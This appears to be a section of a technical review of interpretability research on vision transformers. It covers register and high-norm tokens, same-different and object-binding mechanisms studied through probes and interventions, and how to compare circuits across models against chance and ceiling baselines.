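*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) explains how a high-norm token can look constant across images and still contain information about each one. In DINOv2-G, the highest-norm register has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, but a few huge entries dominate that similarity. Layer normalisation shrinks them before the attention layer uses the token, so smaller entries that vary with the image can then have an effect.

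They also restricted the last attention layer to either patches or registers. In the small and base models, the patches alone almost reproduced the class token's normal output. In the giant model, the registers came closer than the patches did. For one image, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full attention output, even though the attention map over those patches looked clean. Registers can therefore make an attention map easier to read without making it explain the output better.

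These results seem to conflict for DINOv2-G, where registers dominate the last layer's attention output but can be held constant without loss of accuracy. One possible explanation is that the class token also receives the information by other routes. It keeps its own value from the previous layer, which Lappe and Giese left out of their comparison between patches and registers. The tokens would then contain global information, as Darcet and colleagues found, but the model wouldn't depend on them to store it, although it does depend on their constant part.

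Siméoni and colleagues tested different remedies at a much larger scale, in DINOv3 models with 7 billion parameters. Registers removed the high-norm patches, and a learned constant in the attention step removed most of them. But the model without a remedy scored 86.4 per cent on ImageNet and 53.2 on a segmentation test, compared with 86.6 and 53.0 for the model with registers. The effect on norms therefore carried over to DINOv3 without the gain in segmentation that Darcet and colleagues had seen in DINOv2.

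### What the tokens encode in DINOv2-S

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, October 2026) used separate sparse autoencoders to study register tokens and the highest-norm patch tokens in layer 8 of DINOv2-S. A vision-language model described the patches that activated each feature most strongly. Register features mostly matched objects and other high-level concepts, while features from high-norm patches matched textures and backgrounds. The researchers concluded that high-norm tokens are a "texture sink", which differs from the earlier view that they store global information.

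The choice of model weakens this conclusion. Darcet et al. and Baxevanakis et al. both report that DINOv2-S has no separate group of high-norm tokens. Varma et al. took the top 2.37 per cent of patch tokens by norm, but this figure is the share of tokens with a norm above 150 in DINOv2-g. In DINOv2-S, it selects the ordinary tokens with the highest norms. These tokens plausibly represent textures, but that tells us little about the outliers in larger models.

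The researchers also removed the five most active features from each kind of token and compared the model's later representations with the originals. Similarity fell by 48.17 per cent for registers and by 0.31 per cent for high-norm patches. But removing the five least active register features lowered it by 47.05 per cent, so the meaning of the features can hardly explain the drop. Some of the damage may come from the SAE, whose reconstructions of register tokens had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals. Inserting a reconstruction with no features removed would show how much damage the SAE causes.

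Varma and colleagues instead suggest that the model fails once it loses too many registers. Replacing one register with an average changed the representations by about 0.01, and replacing a second raised this to about 0.50. This seems to conflict with *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, which found that holding all four registers fixed in a model of the same size lowered accuracy only from 81.9 to 81.7 per cent. However, the two papers use different measures, and patch representations might change a lot with little effect on classification. Applying both measures to the same edit would easily test this.

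### When one model defines the terms

The fix for high-norm tokens carried over between models better than the explanation for them. Registers absorb these tokens in models trained on labels, captions or images alone, and editing a few neurons does the same in CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. In all three plain ViTs with clear outliers, the outliers contained more information about the class and less about their own pixels than other tokens did, but this didn't hold in the hierarchical models. Three other findings didn't hold in general: that outliers appear only above a minimum model size, that they lose information about their position, and that the tokens with high norms are also the ones that receive high attention. It is still unclear whether any of these models needs the tokens as storage, and the tests with constant values are evidence against it.

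The differences between definitions of an outlier token are hard to see in DINOv2-G, because the tokens with norms above 150 are nearly the same as the top 2 per cent by norm and the tokens that attract most of the attention. In DeiT3-S, most tokens have norms between 200 and 900, so a cut-off of 150 would label almost all of them as outliers. Taking the top 2 per cent would select about 4 of 196 tokens in any model, even if every norm were between 49 and 51. It would be better to check whether the norms in each layer form two separate groups before setting a threshold between them.

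The word "artifact" also covers a bias towards background patches, which has little to do with norms. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the box around the object. The figure was 42.7 per cent for a supervised ViT, 39.8 for OpenCLIP and 45.3 for DINO, compared with 68.4 for a supervised convolutional network. DINO has this bias without any high-norm tokens, and registers didn't reduce it in the other two, so a researcher who sees the high norms disappear can't assume that the bias has gone as well.

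## Do different models use the same procedure? Same-different judgments and object binding

CLIP and DINOv2 could use high-norm tokens the same way and still solve visual problems by different steps. To compare the steps, a researcher needs a task simple enough to write down a plausible procedure in advance, and can then look for each intermediate result in each model. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) does this for the task of judging whether objects in an image are the same or different. It covers ViTs with five kinds of pretraining and one ViT with none.

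### Two tasks with known steps

In the discrimination task, each image contains two objects on a white background, and the correct answer is "same" only if they match in both shape and colour. The 16 shapes and 16 colours make 256 possible objects. The colours include random noise that changes with every image, so two red stars never have identical pixels and a model can't succeed by comparing single pixels.

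The relational match-to-sample (RMTS) task is harder, and children under six struggle with it. The image contains two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if both pairs show the same relation. For example, the answer is "same" for a pair of red stars and a pair of blue crosses, because the objects within each pair match. The answer is also "same" if both pairs are mismatched, but "different" if only one is. A model therefore has to work out the relation within each pair and then compare the two relations.

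The researchers lined the objects up with the patch grid. Each object occupies exactly four patches in models with 14- or 16-pixel patches, and one patch in models with 32-pixel patches, though its position within those patches varies a little. The researchers therefore knew which tokens belonged to which object and could edit one object without changing the other. In an ordinary photograph, many patches contain parts of two objects.

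They fine-tuned CLIP, DINO, DINOv2, MAE and a supervised ViT on each task for 200 passes through 6,400 images, and trained a randomly initialised ViT in the same way. The project grew out of *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), which showed that ViTs tend to compare colour or texture, and that CLIP pretraining weakens this tendency. That work measured accuracy, which can't distinguish two procedures that both give the right answers.

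### Objects first, relations second

Lepori and colleagues first scored how local or global each attention head is. For each of the two objects in an image, they measured the share of attention that the object's patches send outside the object, ignoring the class token. They took the larger of the two shares and averaged it over 1,000 images. For example, if one object's patches send 20 per cent of their attention outside and the other's send 30 per cent, the head scores 0.3 on that image. Heads that score near 0 are local and work within objects, while those near 1 are global.

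In CLIP ViT-B/16, local heads dominate the first six layers and global heads dominate the rest. Counting layers from 0, attention within objects peaks at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaks at layer 6 in the discrimination task. In the RMTS task, it peaks at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaks after that. The task seems to require this order. Lepori and colleagues call the early layers the perceptual stage and the later ones the relational stage.

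After layer 6, nearly all attention from object tokens goes to background tokens. The researchers suggest that the model uses these as registers, and Jiang and colleagues found high-norm tokens forming at about the same depth in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

Attention patterns alone are weak evidence for a procedure, because a model can have the expected pattern and still fail at the task. One of the study's tests shows this. The researchers made 1,024 realistic images of objects on a table and tested the models on them without further training. CLIP's accuracy was 93.9 per cent, while DINOv2's was 48.0 per cent, no better than guessing. DINOv2's attention still moved from within objects to between them, as expected.

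### Swapping one object's colour

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) gives stronger evidence because it edits the model's activations. The researcher first writes down a hypothetical procedure, which for the discrimination task is to extract each object's shape and colour, compare the shapes and the colours separately, and answer "same" if both match. DAS then looks for a part of the residual stream that plays the role of one of the values in this procedure, such as the left object's colour.

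The part need not be a set of neurons. DAS learns a rotation R, which expresses an activation h in new coordinates, and a mask m of zeros and ones, which selects some of the coordinates. It overwrites the selected coordinates of an object in a base image with those of an object in a source image:

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ⊙ R h_base + m ⊙ R h_source]

Here ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts R and m, but not the ViT, until the swap changes the ViT's answer as the hypothesis predicts.

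Suppose the base image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, so the answer is "different". The source image contains a brown circle and a different object, so its answer is "different" too. Each token has two numbers, (a, b), and DAS has found that 0.6a + 0.8b gives the colour and −0.8a + 0.6b gives the shape.

| Token | Numbers in the model | Colour coordinate | Shape coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
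| Orange cross (base) | (−5, 10) | 5 | 10 |
| Brown circle (source) | (2, 11) | 10 | 5 |
| Orange cross after the colour swap | (−2, 14) | 10 | 10 |

The edited token has the colour coordinate of a brown object and the shape coordinate of a cross. If the ViT uses these coordinates as the hypothesis predicts, it should answer "same". Copying the source image's answer couldn't produce this result, because the answer for both images is "different". The edit changes both of the token's original numbers, so a search for a single "colour neuron" would have failed.

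In CLIP's early layers, such swaps worked for shape and for colour on both tasks. From layer 5 onwards they succeeded no more often than chance, so by then the answer no longer depends on the shape and colour stored in the object's own tokens.

Two details make this result more convincing. During DAS training on models with four patches per object, the researchers shuffled the source object's patches, so the swap could succeed only if all four carried the colour of the whole object. They also repeated the swaps with the wrong object from the source image, and the answers changed as predicted no more often than chance.

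The RMTS version is less strict because, in about half of its swaps, copying the source image's overall answer would also count as a success. This may explain why the success rate stays near 50 per cent in deeper layers. DAS can also find coordinates that a model doesn't normally use, which is one of several limits of using it to match a network to a procedure.

### Adding "same" or "different"

Lepori and colleagues next tested whether the comparison works only for colours and shapes that the model already represents. They replaced, for example, the colour coordinates of both objects with the same invented vector and checked whether the answer became "same". In CLIP, this worked best when the vector was the sum of two real colours and less well when it was their average. Vectors drawn from the range of real values rarely worked, and random ones never did. The comparison therefore doesn't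 rely on memorised objects, but it isn't fully abstract. Most of the other models gave similar results.

The RMTS task allows a more direct test of the relational stage, because the model needs an intermediate result for each pair. The researchers trained a linear probe at every layer to read "same" or "different" from a pair's tokens. The probe's weights give one direction for each relation. The researchers then added the direction for the opposite relation to a pair's tokens. If an image shows two matching pairs, one of them red stars, adding the "different" direction to the stars' tokens should change the model's overall answer from "same" to "different", although the stars still match.

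In CLIP, adding the direction for the opposite relation reliably changed the answer at layer 5, where attention within pairs also peaks. Adding the direction for the relation a pair already had made little difference. A single direction changed the answer for pairs of many shapes and colours, which is good evidence that CLIP represents sameness separately from the objects.

In deeper layers, the probe decoded the relation from the tokens just as accurately, but adding the directions no longer reliably changed the answer. Researchers using only probes would have concluded that the relation matters equally at layers 5 and 10.

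### Which models show the stages

| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Local heads first, then global | Shape and colour can be swapped separately | Adding "same" or "different" changes the answer | Accuracy on discrimination / RMTS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 99.3 / 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | Yes, less cleanly | Yes | Yes | 99.5 / 98.2 |
| Supervised | 14.2 | Loosely | Less well | Much less well | 97.5 / 89.3 |
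| DINO | 1.28 | No | Less well | Much less well | 95.6 / 87.7 |
| MAE | 1.28 | No | Less well | Much less well | 98.0 / 93.4 |
| None | 0 | No | Less well | Not reported | 80.5 / 50.1 |

CLIP learned from captions and DINOv2 from images alone, yet every step of the procedure appears in both. This is the strongest evidence so far that an algorithm, not just a method or a set of features, can carry over between pretraining objectives.

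The steps occur at different depths in CLIP and DINOv2. In the RMTS task, attention within pairs peaks at layer 5 in CLIP but at layer 8 in DINOv2, and DINOv2's attention between pairs doesn't peak until the last layer.

MAE did better than the supervised model on both tasks even though its local and global heads are mixed throughout the network, so high accuracy doesn't require a clean division into stages. It may solve the RMTS task by another procedure, or by the same steps in an arrangement that the head scores don't capture.

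The models in which the swaps worked better also tended to be more accurate, including on unfamiliar objects. With only six models, this could simply mean that better pretraining improves both.

### Training a model to work in stages

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the stages help by training ViTs from random weights with two extra losses. The disentanglement loss makes layer 3 store shape in one half of each token's vector and colour in the other half. The pipeline loss rewards attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, within pairs in layers 6 and 7, and, for the RMTS task, between pairs in layers 8 and 9. The training images contained only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour.

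| Extra loss | Discrimination, test accuracy (%) | RMTS, test accuracy (%) | RMTS, new combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Disentanglement | 94.6 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Pipeline | 93.9 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Both | Not reported | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either loss alone was enough for the discrimination task, but the RMTS task needed both. An appendix gives 91.4 per cent instead of 94.1 for what appears to be the same setting, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

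In the appendix, the researchers also tested different combinations of the terms in the pipeline loss. Disentanglement plus the reward for attention within pairs gave 85.6 per cent accuracy on the RMTS task. Without that reward, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent whatever else they included. The reward for attention within objects added little. An untrained model therefore seems to lack mainly separate codes for shape and colour and a push to compare the objects in each pair.

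This experiment shows that learning to work in stages can enable a ViT to learn the task from far less data than CLIP's 400 million images. This causal effect in training doesn't imply that pretrained models succeed because they have stages, and MAE's 93.4 per cent is a reason to doubt that explanation.

### Is the amount of data the reason?

Lepori and colleagues suggest that pretraining scale, rather than the objective, explains which models show the stages. They draw on Raghu and colleagues, who found that ViTs pretrained on more data tend to develop local attention in early layers.

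Their own table supports this in two ways. First, the stages become clearer as the number of pretraining images grows. Second, DINO and MAE both lack the stages, and they learned from the same 1.28 million ImageNet images with very different objectives. DINOv2 has the stages, although its objective builds on DINO's.

The accuracy results fit this pattern less well. MAE outperformed the supervised model despite being trained on a tenth as many images. The models' ranking also depends on the fine-tuning data. When the researchers fine-tuned on only 32 combinations, MAE's RMTS accuracy fell to 85.3 per cent and DINO's rose to 94.7, above the supervised model's 92.3. Differences of a few percentage points between these models are therefore poor evidence for any explanation.

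The results on realistic images are harder to explain by scale. DINOv2 was pretrained on over 100 times as many images as MAE, yet both scored at chance, as did every other model except CLIP. CLIP had almost three times as much data as DINOv2, but it also had captions and a different selection of web images, so any of these differences could account for its success.

Each objective also appears in a single checkpoint, so the data column in the table could stand for other differences, such as DINOv2's distillation.

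Finally, the researchers analysed all the models only after fine-tuning them on the task. Fine-tuning took 200 passes through 6,400 images, or 1.28 million image presentations, about as many as one pass through ImageNet. The stages could have formed during this training. Pretraining must contribute something, because the ViT with random starting weights received the same training and developed no clear stages. But it may only provide a starting point from which the procedure is easy to learn. Scoring the heads before fine-tuning would show whether the move from local to global attention was already there.

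### Object binding without fine-tuning

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of fine-tuning by studying frozen models in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, and they attribute object binding to the pretraining objective. Object binding means grouping the features of one object together, so that a mug's handle goes with the mug and not with the plate behind it. A model that compares whole objects, as CLIP seems to in the same-different tasks, needs some form of binding.

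They trained a probe to tell from two patch vectors, x and y, whether the patches belong to the same object:

p = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The function σ turns the score into a probability. The quadratic probe multiplies the two vectors' entries, which a linear probe can't do. Suppose one entry is +1 for patches of the mug and −1 for patches of the plate. The product is +1 for two patches of the same object and −1 otherwise. A linear probe has only the sum, which is 2 or −2 for matching patches and 0 for the rest, so no single threshold separates the two cases. In DINOv2-L, the quadratic probe was more accurate than a linear one from the middle layers onwards. It was also more accurate than probes that first assign each patch to a class or an object.

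The table gives the best accuracy in any layer on ADE20K, a dataset of photographs with outlined objects. Always answering "different" would be 72.6 per cent accurate.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Depth of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-B | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-L | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-G | 88.8 | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 0.65 |
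| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 0.13 |

MAE's result is even weaker than it looks, because a single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings reached 77.2 per cent. Li and colleagues explain the differences by what each objective rewards. DINOv2 is trained to give similar outputs for different crops that contain the same objects, ImageNet labels usually name the main object, and captions name objects. MAE's pixel reconstruction does less to encourage grouping patches by object.

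These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. MAE also had the least pretraining data of the models compared, which could also explain its weak result. The amount of data doesn't explain the other results well, since CLIP had the most and scored below both DINOv2 and the supervised model. The most useful missing comparison is with the original DINO, which was trained on the same images as MAE. If DINO scored close to DINOv2, the amount of data couldn't explain MAE's weak result.

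The set-up may also favour DINOv2, whose models processed each photograph whole, at 518 pixels. CLIP's native input is 224 pixels, so the researchers cut the photograph into several crops and ran CLIP on each. If a bus spans two crops, attention never connects its front to its back. This could lower CLIP's score for reasons unrelated to its objective, although it wouldn't explain the gap between CLIP and MAE if both worked from crops.

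The causal evidence comes from only one model, DINOv2-L. At layer 18, Li and colleagues used the probe to extract the part of each patch vector that encodes binding, then shuffled these parts among the patches. The overlap between predicted and true objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and the DINO loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced these parts with their average across each object's patches, the overlap rose to 37.0 per cent. The result would be stronger with a control that shuffles an equally large but unrelated part of the vectors. They acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance, or how different objectives produce binding.

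### How far binding reaches

A single accuracy figure can hide a lot, because two random patches of one object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's output depends on the distance d between two patches of the same object and found that

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

fits well. In DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. The length scale λ was about 5.5 patches in DINOv3 and 7.6 in CLIP, and the floor c was 0.43 and 0.42. Accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5 per cent for objects of two to four patches and 61.6 per cent for those of 64 or more.

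The probe is thus much better at detecting that nearby patches belong together than at detecting whole objects. It also often links patches from two different objects of the same class, such as two parked cars. CLIP and the DINO models share this pattern, but because images change smoothly, some of the probe's decline with distance would appear in almost any model. Singal puts more weight on the floor and the confusion between objects of the same class, which simple similarity between patches doesn't fully explain.

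This limits what we can conclude about photographs from the same-different results. Lepori and colleagues used objects that covered at most four patches, the size at which binding works best. A procedure that begins by forming object representations could fail on a larger object, such as a bus that fills half the image.

In MAE, the signal was close to chance, with an area under the curve of 0.54 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.85 in CLIP. Singal tested only one layer per model. Li and colleagues found MAE's best layer near the start of the network, so a test at a later layer could have missed part of the signal.

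### More evidence on scale and objective

Lepori and colleagues studied a procedure after fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues decoded information from frozen models, so both could be right. The objective might determine whether a model groups patches into objects, and the amount of data might determine how easily it learns to compare those objects.

Two other studies suggest that data can't be the whole explanation. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) measured sensitivity to the global structure of an image. MAE, trained on ImageNet, kept this sensitivity through its layers better than CLIP models trained on about 2 billion image–text pairs, and DINOv2 did worse than either. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one for object binding, so MAE's weakness at binding doesn't extend to every judgment about how parts fit together.

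In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture, images and training settings. CLIP's embeddings still responded more to object categories and text, and DINO's more to colours and styles. The objective therefore affects what a model represents even when the data is fixed. The researchers didn't examine which procedures the models used. Settling the dispute would require similar controls, along with interventions like those in the same-different study.

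### Mental rotation

In a classic psychology experiment, people judge whether two pictures show the same block figure from different angles or a figure and its mirror image. They take longer when the angle between the views is larger, as if they were turning the figure in their minds. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) tests a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, each in three sizes, on versions of this task. The images show block figures, rotated text and scenes with fruit on a table, and each of the seven datasets has 20,000 pairs.

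They ran each image in a pair through the frozen model separately, averaged its patch tokens at every layer, and trained a small classifier to compare the two averages. CLIP and the DINO models generally did better than the supervised ViT, and middle layers usually did better than the last. When the block figures could rotate freely, only the largest DINOv3 model did better than chance, and only around layer 18. Accuracy fell as the rotation angle grew, much as people take longer to respond at larger angles.

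These results don't show that a ViT rotates anything. The ViT processes the two images separately, and the added classifier compares them. A ViT also performs the same number of steps whatever the angle. The models have in common information about an object's pose, which several different procedures could use. In the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the vectors for a turning block figure form a smooth loop in the middle layers, but Mason and colleagues didn't move a vector along the loop to see whether the answer changed.

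MAE failed at every layer in the rotation study. The study's suggested explanation is that reconstruction doesn't capture the necessary geometry, but averaging the patch tokens may be the cause instead. *SpaRRTa* (2026) tested whether models represent the spatial relations between objects, and MAE improved a great deal when the classifier could weight individual patches. Its patch tokens contain spatial information that averaging destroys. MAE and the supervised ViT, which did worst in the rotation study, also had far less pretraining data than the other models, so the study can't show whether the amount of data or the pretraining objective explains their poor results.

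Models trained with different objectives often give similar decoding results. In *Sophon* (2026), a linear probe decoded the direction from one object to another with about 85 per cent accuracy in DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP, mostly from middle layers. According to *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), a simple multiplicative formula describes how small models trained from scratch combine concepts, but it fits neither CLIP nor DINOv2. CLIP and DINOv2 may still combine concepts differently from each other.

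### Interventions in more than one model

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) intervened in two models without fine-tuning either on the task. They made pairs of images by rearranging the same 16 square pieces, for example into a wolf and an elephant. A model scores a point only if it recognises both images. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1.2 per cent of the time. DINOv2-B scored 61.1 per cent, a supervised ViT-B/16 scored 23.6 per cent, and a SigLIP model of the same size scored 77.8 per cent, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than the supervised model's.

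They then restricted attention in one layer at a time. When DINOv2's patches could attend only to patches one or two steps away, the score and the class token changed sharply, most of all in the middle layers. When the patches could attend only to more distant ones, little changed. The supervised model depended less on long-range attention. Its score had less room to fall, so the change in the class token is the better way to compare the two models.

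Lepori and colleagues likewise found that attention in DINOv2 begins to connect separate objects in the middle layers. This agreement makes it less likely that fine-tuning alone created the move from local to global processing. But the models Doshi and colleagues compared differ in data and patch size as well as objective. Blocking attention also shows only that a model needs distant patches, not what it computes from them.

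Interventions can locate a procedure more precisely. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) hid the notch of an arrowhead-like shape and had BEiT, which was pretrained by reconstruction, fill in the hidden region. BEiT usually closed the notch to form a triangle, but it tended to preserve the notch when they scaled the output of one first-layer head to 0.3 of its normal strength. They studied only BEiT, and repeating the test on CLIP or DINOv2 would require adding an output that can fill in hidden regions.

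Ding and colleagues studied icon circuits in two models, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and DINOv2-B. For DINOv2, they replaced the text vector with the average vector of icons for a concept such as "angry". The progression from colours and simple shapes to objects appears in both models. When an icon contains a written word, however, DINOv2 relies much less than OpenCLIP on features for text, as expected for a model trained without captions.

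The labels may make features in CLIP and DINOv2 look more similar than they are. Labels can come only from the list of things that the annotators' software found in the icon, and the list is the same for both models. If an icon shows a face and a fire, features in the two models will have similar labels even if they respond to different aspects of the image.

Ding and colleagues added noise to the circuit's most influential features in CLIP, which greatly reduced the probability of the correct concept. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. The circuit is therefore causal in CLIP, but they report no interventions on its counterpart in DINOv2.

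The studies differ in how many models they decoded information from and how many they edited:

| Study | Models compared by decoding or description | Models with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | All six, after training on the task | All six for shape and colour, the five pretrained ones for "same" and "different" |
| Li and colleagues | Four sizes of DINOv2, CLIP, supervised, MAE | DINOv2-L |
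| Singal | DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP, MAE | None |
| Mason and colleagues | Supervised, CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3, MAE | None |
| Doshi and colleagues | 86 models | DINOv2-B, supervised ViT-B/16 |
| Ding and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2-B | CLIP |

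## When two circuits count as the same

Lepori and colleagues could compare CLIP with DINOv2 because they had listed the steps of the task in advance. For most behaviours no such list exists, and a researcher has only two circuits, each a set of edges between numbered heads and MLPs. Heads with the same number may have different functions in the two models, so the researcher first has to work out which parts correspond.

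### Pairing the parts of two models

A researcher can pair heads by activation, which means running both models on the same images and pairing the heads whose outputs vary together. This method can produce matches by chance. Two base-size ViTs have 144 heads each, so every head in one model has 144 possible partners in the other, and the best of 144 correlations will usually be well above zero even if no two heads do the same thing. Gröger and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons of whole layers. Chance matches are a bigger problem if several heads may share a partner, because one head that responds to almost everything could then match half the heads in the other model.

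Pairing by function matches heads that do the same thing. Walmer and colleagues found heads in six ViTs that attend to the adjacent patch in a fixed direction, so a researcher could pair a "left neighbour" head in CLIP with one in DINO. But if each model has ten such heads, the description doesn't determine which head in CLIP goes with which in DINO. A researcher who tries several pairings and keeps the one that makes the circuits look most similar will overestimate the overlap.

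The remaining option is to train a map from one model's activations to the other's, or a dictionary that both models share. This can match a feature that is in a single head in one model and spread over five in the other. However, a more flexible map can more easily match parts that are largely unrelated.

### Chance and ceiling

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models have 1,000 edges each and that each circuit keeps 10 per cent of them. Two random circuits of 100 edges will share about 10, and 190 edges will be in at least one of them. Their expected Jaccard overlap is therefore about 10/190 = 0.05. For circuits that each keep a share p of the edges, it is roughly

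J_chance = p / (2 − p)

The ceiling is well below 1, because a second search in the same model rarely returns exactly the same circuit. If repeated runs overlap by 0.70 and the circuits from the two models overlap by 0.45, the comparison between models has covered

(0.45 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.62

of the distance from chance to the ceiling. That is a much better result than a raw overlap of 0.45 suggests.

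But this calculation ignores how the heads were matched. Suppose the researcher paired them by their activity on photographs of dogs. This matched the 200 edges most active on dogs in one model with the 200 most active in the other, but paired the individual edges within those groups wrongly. Both circuits are for dogs, so each takes all 100 of its edges from its model's group of 200. Two random selections of 100 edges from 200 share about 50, so the overlap would be about 50/150 = 0.33 even though the models' individual edges don't correspond.

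| Invented baseline | Overlap | Position of 0.45 between the baseline and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges, no matching | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Random edges among those that matching lines up | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Circuits for two unrelated tasks, after matching | 0.40 | 0.17 |

To get the right baseline, the researcher has to run random circuits through the whole procedure, including the matching, and draw them from edges about as active as those in the real circuits. It also helps to match the heads on one set of images and find the circuits on another.

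Errors in matching heads can also lower the overlap. An edge has two ends, so if 80 per cent of the heads have the right partner, only about 64 per cent of the edges between heads are matched correctly. Two identical circuits would then score about 0.64/1.36 = 0.47. Repeated runs in a single model need no matching, so they set the ceiling too high for a comparison between models. A fairer ceiling would come from two models trained with the same recipe from different random starts and matched in the same way. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads across retrained copies of the same language-model architecture, and points out that researchers rarely test circuits like this.

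In practice, the ceiling can be very low. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of the language model Pythia, with three runs for each kind of input. In the largest model, circuits for the same kind of input overlapped by 0.385 on average, and circuits for different kinds by 0.366. Without the first figure, the second would look like good evidence that the circuits differ. But these circuits keep about 2.8 per cent of the edges, so chance overlap is about 0.014, and 0.366 is 95 per cent of the way from chance to the ceiling. Vi-CD's ceiling in ViTs was higher, at 0.6 to 0.8, but the ceiling would have to be measured again for any other method.

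The last row of the table reflects a problem that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found in five language models and six tasks. They used two methods to find circuits made of whole heads and MLPs. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. For that method's circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs.

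If a dog circuit found in CLIP has little overlap with one found in DINO by a different method, the gap may reflect only the methods, while a high overlap could come from parts that both models use for every image. The size of the units matters too. Li and Subramani also built circuits from single MLP neurons, which were much more specific to a task. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9 per cent of the circuit for each example, compared with 88.6 per cent for heads and MLPs.

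### Why one behaviour can have many circuits

Suppose two heads each write enough information about dogs to the class token for the model to answer "dog". A search that removes unneeded parts one at a time will drop whichever head it tests first, and must then keep the other. Testing them in the reverse order gives a different circuit. Both circuits reproduce the answer, and neither is more correct.

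Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative circuits and interpretations in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested its subnetworks one by one and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then worked out which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could stand for, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

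Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for a part of the network that behaves like it. XOR has many formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons where swapping activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the network had 159 such mappings from algorithm to neurons in all.

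As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and none of the networks had only one.

Some of these explanations may differ only in connections that do nothing, because a circuit didn't have to be minimal to count. The networks were also tiny and computed one function each. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling after four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a ViT with 1,000 classes to separate has fewer competing explanations. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

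Méloux and colleagues note that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But an auditor who wants to switch off a behaviour often needs to know about the alternatives. In the example with two dog heads, disabling the first leaves the second in place, and the model still outputs "dog".

### Different edges with the same function

If a model has many valid circuits, a difference between two of them may mean nothing. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words such as A B C D, then some distracting words, then A B C again, and must continue with D. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare, so they searched for circuits separately on words from four frequency bands. They used ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, much as Vi-CD does.

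The circuits for rare and common words differed in structure but seemed to function similarly. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were bigger, and in all five models circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. To test whether these differences reflected specialisation, the researchers added the edges found in only one band's circuit to the core that all the circuits shared. Edges specialised for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words, but the added edges improved accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. The edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also indicated that the activations were interchangeable.

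Some circuits transferred better than others. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on common ones, but circuits for common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a grammar task where those circuits weren't consistently larger, the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

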